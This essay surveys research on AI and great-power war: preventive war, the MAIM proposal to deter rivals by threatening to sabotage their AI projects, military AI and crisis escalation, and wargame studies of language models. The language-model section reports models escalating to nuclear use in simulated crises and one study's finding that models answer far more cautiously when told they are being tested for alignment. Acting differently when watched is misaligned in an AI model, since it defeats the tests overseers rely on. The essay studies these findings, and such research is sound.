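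Perfect defence looks even harder. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that can no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. Governments have failed for decades to stop drug smuggling, and Ukraine recently smuggled attack drones deep into Russia and used them against airfields.

Fearon argues that if deterrence survives, even an enormous economic lead gives a country less of an advantage than people expect. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid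 the side with the better army.

People who expect a decisive advantage can reply that a superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of, which is impossible to refute. Fearon answers that if any ability consistent with physics is allowed, there are endless threats and no way to prepare for them. He admits he has no defence against an AI that could brainwash generals, but adds that in that case nuclear weapons might not be among anyone's five biggest problems.

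Fearon has the stronger argument on the narrow question of a clean, reliable first strike, but he is less reassuring about the years before countries could adapt. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against nuclear forces as they are now arranged, and that rushing to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive. New submarines and command systems take years to build, so a country could be vulnerable for a while even if it eventually became secure.

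A false belief about what a rival's AI can do could also do harm. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a report warning that a system for tracking launchers could be destabilising if others merely thought it worked. The report also suggested that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than an effective one. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted as missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are often very inaccurate, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, but worries more that each side will fear the other's first strike in a crisis that has already begun.

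Two other contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether more speed would help. Sarah Kreps expects most of the danger to come before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues, in effect, that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency at least as much as on speed, but a government that thinks it is in a race for dominance has little reason to disclose its progress.

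### Deterring the race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage one another's AI projects rather than wait to see who is right about nuclear deterrence. They want to make the threat of sabotage a source of stability, and they call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. Rivals couldn't rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

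The most likely way to gain such a lead is through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become a very long one.

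A state that used AI systems to build better ones, with people barely supervising the work, might also lose control of what they built. That would endanger its allies as well as its enemies, so rivals would have a reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or fail.

Rival powers would also have the means to attack. The data centres used to train advanced AI are large and give off so much heat that they are difficult to bury. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. A rival could start with a cyberattack to spoil a training run and, if that failed, escalate to missile strikes on the data centres. A state that foresaw this would see little point in trying to dominate, so it would develop AI more slowly and let other powers see what it was doing.

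Sabotage can make sense even when war doesn't. In the earlier model, sabotage that preserved the balance of power would save the declining state Δ*F*. If *F* is 10, the expected fall Δ is 0.25 and the sabotage has an even chance of working, its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.25 × 10, or 1.25. The attacker might lose only 0.2 by launching a cyberattack. But if the attack also carries a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 8, the expected loss rises to 1, and at 20 per cent it rises to 1.8. The attack is worth making at 10 per cent but not at 20. The case for sabotage therefore depends heavily on both sides being able to keep it from escalating.

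Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on a ladder of responses, so that a cyberattack doesn't look like the start of a general war. They also propose that states build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what goes on inside to avoid panic. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement will hold for some years, until governments can build a more stable one that lets each side verify what the other is doing.

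*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as an alternative to racing, since both sides end up slower, but the first drawback it lists for MAIM is military escalation.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the United States is ahead. Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney estimates about a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, the estimated chance that the United States would back down is also about 60 per cent. Multiplying the three gives about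 a 25 per cent chance that all of these steps would occur.

By the same estimates, there is a 42 per cent chance that China attacks American AI projects (0.7 × 0.6), and about a 17 per cent chance that it attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second outcome might not lead to war, since Washington could simply repair the damage and carry on. But it would be a dangerous confrontation, and it is only somewhat less likely than the outcome MAIM's supporters want, which has a 25 per cent chance. Delaney presents these estimates as one researcher's judgement.

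### Would the threat hold?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote one of the main critiques of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's later summary, they doubt the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker could set back a rival's AI project without destroying all of it, by hacking a laboratory or cutting off its chips. Delaney agrees that computing power is concentrated enough to make sabotage fairly easy today, but adds that developers could spread training across many sites or move it into hardened underground ones. Either would take a lot of time and money. The threat of sabotage is therefore probably credible now, but it may weaken as AI companies build more data centres.

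Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. AI development has no such moment. A country could add computing power a little at a time and never take a step big enough to justify bombing it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of deterrence and concludes that the present proposal doesn't meet the conditions.

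Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursive AI self-improvement as a red line, but they deny that deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody has specified what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never shot drones down.

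These are good examples of vague threats that work, but they concern acts that are easy to see, such as a blackout or a drone over Poland. A change in how a company does its research is much less obvious. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents already play such a large part in AI engineering that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may have begun. The proposed red line is fully autonomous research, and a rival would have to work out how close a company was to it from stolen documents and satellite pictures.

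David Abecassis, another critic, warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If it proves too fast, they would set red lines earlier and with wider margins, though those lines would be easier to cross by accident and harder to justify fighting over.

Even a believable threat may not deter a state. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well continue. If it reached superintelligence before the attack came, it could also prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and everyone else would see its refusal to negotiate as a warning. They also doubt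 that any state would persist in the face of such a response. If they are wrong about that, MAIM delays the race without preventing it and leaves the rivals angrier.

The most serious objection is that the threats could start the war they are meant to prevent. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM works only if each side stays ready to strike first. Each would watch the other with almost paranoid intensity and would have to act on uncertain intelligence.

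Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on striking first, but argue that the danger comes from building superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. Without an agreed ladder of responses, they say, a frightened state might do something worse than sabotage, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals. They also note that sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who did it. This may serve the saboteur's aims, but the victim may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary accident for an attack.

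*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) lends each side some support. An earlier RAND model had treated the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Root analyzes a series of games and finds that rational players would settle into mutual sabotage. Pre-emptive strikes reduce stability, while shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control can give the players a reason to cooperate on limiting the spread of the technology. Even if sabotage is a natural outcome of such a game, it does not follow that governments should plan for it.

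These disputes rest on a disagreement about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps over a long period, with AI advancing faster in some fields than in others and years passing between a discovery and a usable weapon. If so, no single moment would offer absolute dominance or justify an attack to prevent it. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium," in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also gather better intelligence, keep up with each other's progress, and prepare their societies to withstand attacks and accidents.

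*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make rivals more confident that it would not dominate them if it gained the power to. It would only need to remove enough of their doubts to keep war unattractive. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind a country once it had overwhelming power, although such a country might train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

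MAIM adds danger for little benefit if Mazarr is right about the pace of AI progress. But if Hendrycks is right, promises of restraint will fail when they are most needed, for the reason Fearon's model gives. The best evidence would be a clear sign of how quickly automated research speeds up AI progress, but governments might have little time left to choose once they had it.

### Data centres and chip factories as targets

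The two camps give opposite advice about how to build data centres. In the passages Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AGI development across many hardened sites, so that an attack on a few of them couldn't stop it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend a more resilient AI industry, as part of a plan to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than to win the race to it. Under MAIM, though, data centres should stay vulnerable enough for the threat of sabotage to work. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might even want American companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could hack them instead of bombing them.

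Both pieces of advice make sense separately. A well-protected site is a poor target, and a visible, exposed one leaves a nervous rival less to guess about. But moving from exposed to protected sites is risky, because hardening takes years and is hard to hide. A rival that watches it happen learns that its chance to interfere is running out, which, by the logic of preventive war, is a reason to act sooner. A government that wants resilient data centres would do better to build them that way early, before anyone believes that AGI is close.

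Mueller groups the ways of preventing an attack into making it fail, threatening to punish the attacker, and giving the rival reasons not to want to attack. Threatening punishment is the weakest of these against sabotage, because a government can't credibly threaten an attacker it can't identify. It works better against missiles, whose origin is usually clear.

In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. But the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons, so the strikes don't show that China would bomb a data centre in Texas, or that the United States would bomb one in China.

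Chip factories may matter more than data centres, and the most important ones are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Capturing them would probably do China little good in the short run, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and a war would almost certainly stop production. But China might gain enough just from stopping production. American AI companies rely on those factories, so a blockade could slow the whole American AI industry without an attack on the United States itself. A Chinese government would find a blockade more tempting if it felt it was losing the race, partly because American export controls kept it from buying the best chips, than if it expected to keep pace.

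Taiwan's chip factories also discourage war, because China's economy uses their chips and would suffer if the supply stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. That would reduce what China could gain from a blockade, but it could also reduce what the United States would lose by letting Taiwan fall, and Beijing might then judge an invasion less risky. Nobody can be sure which effect would be larger.

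Fearon suggests that better targeting with AI might also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He notes that those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He would protect them the way nuclear powers protect their deterrents, by keeping missiles on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers that are hard to find. A temporary lead in AI could matter in a war over Taiwan, even though it wouldn't against a nuclear arsenal, because neither great power's survival would be at stake.

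Delaney observes that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, strikes on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish. Such an attack may therefore be more likely during a war that began over territory than as the start of a war over AI.

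## Could AI in military systems turn a crisis into a war?

A crisis or war can escalate through error or misreading, even though no leader intended it. This is called inadvertent escalation, and it differs from preventive war, which a leader decides to start. Armed forces now use AI to find targets, steer weapons and sort intelligence, and any of these uses could make a crisis harder to control.

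### Less time to decide

When an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet radar operators couldn't know that its pilot was lost. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Luck helped, because the Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to shoot the plane down. But people also had time to think. Soviet commanders could see that a lone plane was doing no harm, and they ordered only an interception. The American fighter pilots never had to decide whether to fire their nuclear missiles. Kennedy then explained the flight to Khrushchev and expressed regret. Software that treated any intruder during an alert as the start of an attack would have removed most of these chances to correct the mistake.

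AI could also shorten the time leaders have to respond to an attack. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. AI guidance helps hypersonic glide weapons steer around radars and defences, so the defender detects them later and may have less than ten minutes. Leaders under that pressure tend to fix on the first ideas anyone proposes. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the frantic early days, and Kennedy's advisers dropped them after longer discussion. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists short decision times and high stress among the key features of a nuclear crisis.

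A government that is confident its submarines would survive a first strike doesn't have to hurry when warning is short, because it can wait to see whether the missiles land and still retaliate. The danger of a hasty launch is greatest when a country doubts its second-strike capability or its leaders expect to die in the first strike.

### Machines that react to one another

In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways in which existing AI could affect the decision to go to war. The first is through decision aids, which give leaders predictions or advice but leave the choice to them. The second is through automated self-defence, in which a machine takes the step that starts the fighting, for instance when underwater or aerial drones meet, or when software responds to a cyberattack.

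Suppose two rival navies send drones into the same strait. One drone's software classifies a close pass as an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back, and the automatic defences on a nearby ship join in. By the time officers have watched the recordings, sailors are dead and both governments face public demands to respond. AI Frontiers adds that no country will reveal in advance what its military AI can do, so rival systems may interact for the first time during a crisis, when nobody has seen how they respond to each other.

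This chain is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly reasoning about how such systems might behave. Drones can also make a clash easier to contain. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing people would be a disproportionate response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The risk probably depends more on whether the fighting reaches crewed ships before a person can stop it than on whether drones fight one another.

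### False alarms and intruders in nuclear command

American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, according to a count cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). Officers had to assess each one before ruling out an attack.

How believable an alarm is depends partly on what leaders already expect. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is:

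(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1 per cent

In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. The same calculation then gives about a 91 per cent chance that an alarm is real. Before the crisis, officers would have blamed the same alarm on a fault, and the equipment is no more reliable now than it was then.

AI might make false alarms much rarer, which would be a large benefit, but each remaining false alarm would be more convincing. If false alarms occurred on only one day in 100,000, an alarm would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real on an ordinary day and more than a 99 per cent chance during the crisis. Such a system would also have little relevant training data, since nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack.

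An intruder in a computer network could cause similar fear. Suppose one country tracks a rival's conventional forces by breaking into a military network that also carries nuclear warnings or orders. The defenders find the intruder but can't tell whether it is spying or preparing to cut their communications. Fearing they may soon be unable to retaliate, they put nuclear forces on higher alert. The first country sees the alert and concludes that an attack is coming.

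Such haste can weaken safeguards. Kempkey and colleagues describe how the Air Force rushed its new Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana during the Cuban missile crisis. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could have launched them without authorisation.

Public evidence on AI and this kind of intrusion is thin, partly because governments keep it secret. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by current or former staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists new ways of disrupting nuclear command and control among the threats American researchers are studying, but gives no details. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a related danger. In a conventional war, each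 side will want to attack the other's sensors and computers. A side that blinds its rival too thoroughly might set off something like the "dead hand", a fast automated system the Soviet Union built to launch its nuclear weapons.

### Advice that leaders trust too much

Wars often begin when an aggressor thinks a new technology will bring quick and easy victory, according to Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*. Germany's leaders expected to defeat France rapidly in 1914, partly because of their country's railways and heavy industry. American officials expected precision weapons to make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy, but a long war followed the quick overthrow of Saddam Hussein. AI could encourage the same hope, especially if it seemed to offer a fast way to disable an enemy's leadership.

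In Fearon's $100 example, no deal is possible once both states expect more than a 70 per cent chance of victory, because each would then need more than $50 to prefer a deal to war. Two armies could sincerely become this optimistic if each trained its software on its own exercises and knew little about the other's.

These historical cases leave out the crises in which leaders had impressive new weapons and didn't fight. Studying only the wars makes such weapons look like a stronger cause of war than they are. Blattman makes the same point about vain leaders and old hatreds.

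A leader can also go wrong by believing a false warning from a machine. Erskine and Miller describe automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. They think language models make it worse, because fluent answers look carefully judged. An AI-written intelligence summary might contain a confident but false warning that a rival is about to strike. If hurried officials don't check it, planners could prepare options that assume it is true, and a president could choose among them. A person would still make the decision, as governments have promised for nuclear weapons, but it would be based on the false warning.

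### Fabricated evidence in a crisis

A convincing fake video could show a general ordering an attack, or soldiers killing civilians. The accused government's denial would prove little, since a guilty government would deny it too. The public would demand a response, and leaders might act before analysts had finished checking the video. Once people know that such fakes exist, they can also more easily dismiss a genuine message meant to calm the crisis.

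AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to and spread AI-generated images online. Kempkey and colleagues cite research arguing that fakes can fabricate a provocation, hide who made it and leave less time to decide. They admit that most research on disinformation concerns polarisation, terrorism and conflict within countries. The idea that disinformation would also push two great powers towards war is their own hypothesis.

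Governments can guard against fabricated media by calling each other directly, comparing a video with satellite images, or attaching records of origin to genuine footage. These methods work better for officials in private than for a frightened public, so fabricated media may be most dangerous where leaders fear looking weak at home.

### When language models play the leaders

Several research teams have tested how language models behave in invented crises. Most of these experiments have no human players to compare the models with, but an older one does. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The players advised the president on how an American carrier group should deal with a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. In the second of two moves, they learned that an AI weapon had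 misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, and one model wrote the discussion for a whole team. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 of these games for each set-up.

Players could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 picked 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched the experts on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for targeting. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions showed what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony", so a president who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among advisers would have seen little disagreement.

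A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a 2024 wargame in which all five AI models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The least predictable and most aggressive model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback. These models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study got similar results from twelve newer ones.

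*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the experiment that drew the most attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs, with each model leading one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's move and announced an intention, then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention, and both sides moved at once.

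In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the other details in those scenarios.

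The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. To imitate the confusion of war, the program also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally replaced by one up to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an internet forum, objects that these accidents always escalated the conflict and that Payne's totals count them as the models' own behaviour.

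The objection matters most for the worst outcomes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but Gemini chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. (A few of Payne's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose it, but the main text clearly says it didn't.) The 95 per cent figure is also a share of games, not of decisions. On the critique's reading of the data, even the most aggressive model used tactical weapons or went further in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

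*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a long game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers then varied the country in charge and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models (versions of Claude, DeepSeek, ERNIE, Gemini, GLM, GPT, Llama and Qwen) answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

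The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias.

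The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official who asked only once would not learn that a second answer might differ. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether experts would be more consistent or less willing to make nuclear threats. The models also couldn't ask for more information or make a conditional offer, as a diplomat might.

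How cautious a model looks can depend on the test. GPT-5.2, which took part in both experiments, used nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues but in 64 per cent of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games that long (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and an opponent that was escalating too.

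A reassuring score on a safety test may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in a real command centre. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, and the models gave less weight to the chance of winning. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

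These experiments are good evidence that a model's recommendation can depend on details an official might never notice. They are weak evidence about how often AI would start a war, because none of them measures how a leader would respond to that advice.

### Why AI might also steady a crisis

Leaders have strong reasons to keep nuclear decisions to themselves. AI Frontiers argues that few politicians would surrender the most important choice of their lives to a machine, and that the public would protest if an elected leader proposed it. Authoritarian leaders have even less reason to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none about using AI for nuclear decisions.

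This is a good answer to the fear that a government will let a computer launch its missiles. It is less reassuring about bad advice or a false warning, because leaders who guard their authority still depend on others for information. AI Frontiers accepts this, and its concern is that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

One experiment suggests that experienced officials may handle a rival's AI calmly. In 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with two groups, totalling 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. Both groups faced the same opponent, which escalated on a fixed schedule, but only one group knew how advanced the opponent's AI was. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' responses. In both groups, more than 60 per cent of players combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure,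 and nobody relied on military action alone.

With only 29 players, however, the games could easily have missed a real difference. They also tested how knowledge of a rival's AI affected players, not what happens when players get bad advice from their own AI. Players who didn't know the rival's capabilities worried about them and wanted more diplomatic contact to find out. Seeking contact may be the healthiest response to uncertainty, but it depends on the rival answering.

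CSIS also argues that writers who warn about AI often forget that better information can calm a crisis. If software helps each side see that the other's troops are training, not preparing to invade, neither has to assume the worst. AI could also have helped in 1962 by tracing the U-2's path and showing that it looked like a navigational error. Faster analysis would leave leaders more of their few minutes to think, provided they didn't use the time saved to act sooner.

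AI could also help monitor arms-control agreements. Software that compares thousands of satellite images might help inspectors find an undeclared missile site, which would make cheating harder and treaties easier to trust. But the same software could help an attacker find hidden launchers, so a country might reasonably accept a count of its launchers but refuse to let a rival track them every hour. AI itself is harder to inspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model would make a catastrophic decision in military use.

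### How a smaller war could draw in the great powers

Crises between great powers often begin in other countries' wars. Kempkey and colleagues examine three pathways from these smaller wars to a great power conflict. The most direct is a proxy war, in which rival great powers support opposing sides. They describe the risk as a chain of four factors multiplied together:

smaller wars × share that draw in rival great powers × share of those that escalate × share in which de-escalation fails

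A hypothetical example shows why the failure rate of efforts to calm a crisis deserves attention. Suppose that 10 per cent of smaller wars draw in great powers on opposing sides, that 20 per cent of those bring the powers close to fighting, and that efforts to calm things down then fail 5 per cent of the time. One smaller war in 1,000 would lead to a great power war (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05). If those efforts failed 10 per cent of the time, the risk would double, even though they would still work in nine cases out of ten.

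AI could affect several of these factors. Cheap drones let a great power help a friend without sending troops, so it may get involved in more wars. An autonomous weapon might hit the other patron's ship or advisers by mistake, and fake videos or shorter decision times could make the incident harder to settle. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case. If a Chinese ship caused deaths on a Philippine vessel near Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, the Philippines could ask the United States to honour its defence treaty. They also point to Sudan, where at least six outside states are supporting the warring sides and Russia has negotiated for a naval base.

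The best argument against this fear is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was high but governments managed it, sometimes barely. Those governments could communicate directly, had hours to decide and had some control over how closely they tied themselves to the forces they backed. In about 41 per cent of 58 historical cases where a great power promised to defend an ally, the adversary escalated anyway.

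That reply is partly convincing. Even if 40 proxy wars had passed without a superpower war, the risk in each could still have been as high as about 7 per cent, by the usual statistical threshold. The record is also worse if the Korean War counts as a great power war. But some of the evidence of close calls, such as the false alarms, concerns nuclear forces in general and is of little use for judging the risk from proxy wars. Using proxies can even help great powers avoid fighting each other directly. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its relations with NATO became far more dangerous after it abandoned that approach and invaded openly in 2022.

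Smaller wars could also make great power crises more common, even if none of them spreads, by creating mistrust, breaking norms and changing alliances. Three military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia, while Armenia moved closer to the West after Russia, busy in Ukraine, failed to protect Armenian interests against Azerbaijan. Rivals may be tempted to test these new and uncertain commitments. Kempkey and colleagues treat the effect as a multiplier on the existing risk of great power war, so a value of 1.2 would raise that risk by a fifth, even if each smaller war seemed harmless. In 2024 the world had 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946, so small effects could add up. But realignment might also produce clearer spheres of influence and fewer disputes.

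The third pathway is through weapons. Both sides in the Ukraine war are testing military AI. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and some Russian attack drones recognise targets on their own during the last part of their flight. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade parts and battlefield lessons, and other armed forces are spending more on drones because they have seen them work. If AI appears to favour whoever attacks first, this competition could make a crisis between great powers more dangerous.

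The war in Ukraine may so far be evidence to the contrary, because cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks extremely expensive, which helps defenders. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up military AI, but they regard the effect on the chance of great power war as uncertain and possibly modest. When they call other increases in risk "likely", they mean that the increases are probable, not that they are large. They also don't estimate the danger from direct great power rivalry, so they can't show that smaller wars matter nearly as much.

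## Why do people who disagree about AI endorse this goal?

People who work on AI and security disagree widely about where AI is heading. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security specialists, most of whom had worked for the American government. The median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The specialists also split evenly, 39 per cent on each side, over whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quotes the retired general Jack Shanahan on leaders who hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

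People who disagree about AI can share a goal only if it does some good whichever of them is right. Reducing the risk of great power war comes closer to meeting that condition than most goals in AI governance.

### Goals that might backfire

In a 2020 article for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser gave tighter regulation and faster AI progress as examples of sign uncertainty, where it is unclear whether a change would help or hurt. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, but it would also leave less time to develop and test safeguards. By 2021, after hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser saw very little agreement on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether slower AI progress would be safer.

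Uncertainty about which view of AI is right can change which goal a funder should choose. Suppose a funder gives each of two views a 50% chance of being right. Speeding up AI would do 100 units of good if the first view is right and 80 units of harm if the second is, for an average of 10 units of good. Reducing the risk of war would do 30 units of good if the first is right and 20 if the second is, for an average of 25. The funder should choose to reduce the risk of war, even though speeding up AI might do far more good. Two people who were each certain of a different view could also both support reducing the risk of war, because it does good on either view.

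A lower risk of war seems to help whichever side is right in the main disagreements about AI, as assumed in the example. If AGI arrives within a few years, governments will have little time to build trust, so their hostility to each other at the start matters. If it takes decades, the United States and China will have nuclear weapons, a dispute over Taiwan and increasingly automated armed forces throughout that time.

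People also disagree about which danger is worst. Those who worry about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen want governments to warn one another about such plots. Those who worry about losing control of AI want developers to have time to be careful. Rivals on the edge of war will probably neither share warnings nor give developers that time. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy still have good reason to prevent a war that could kill tens of millions.

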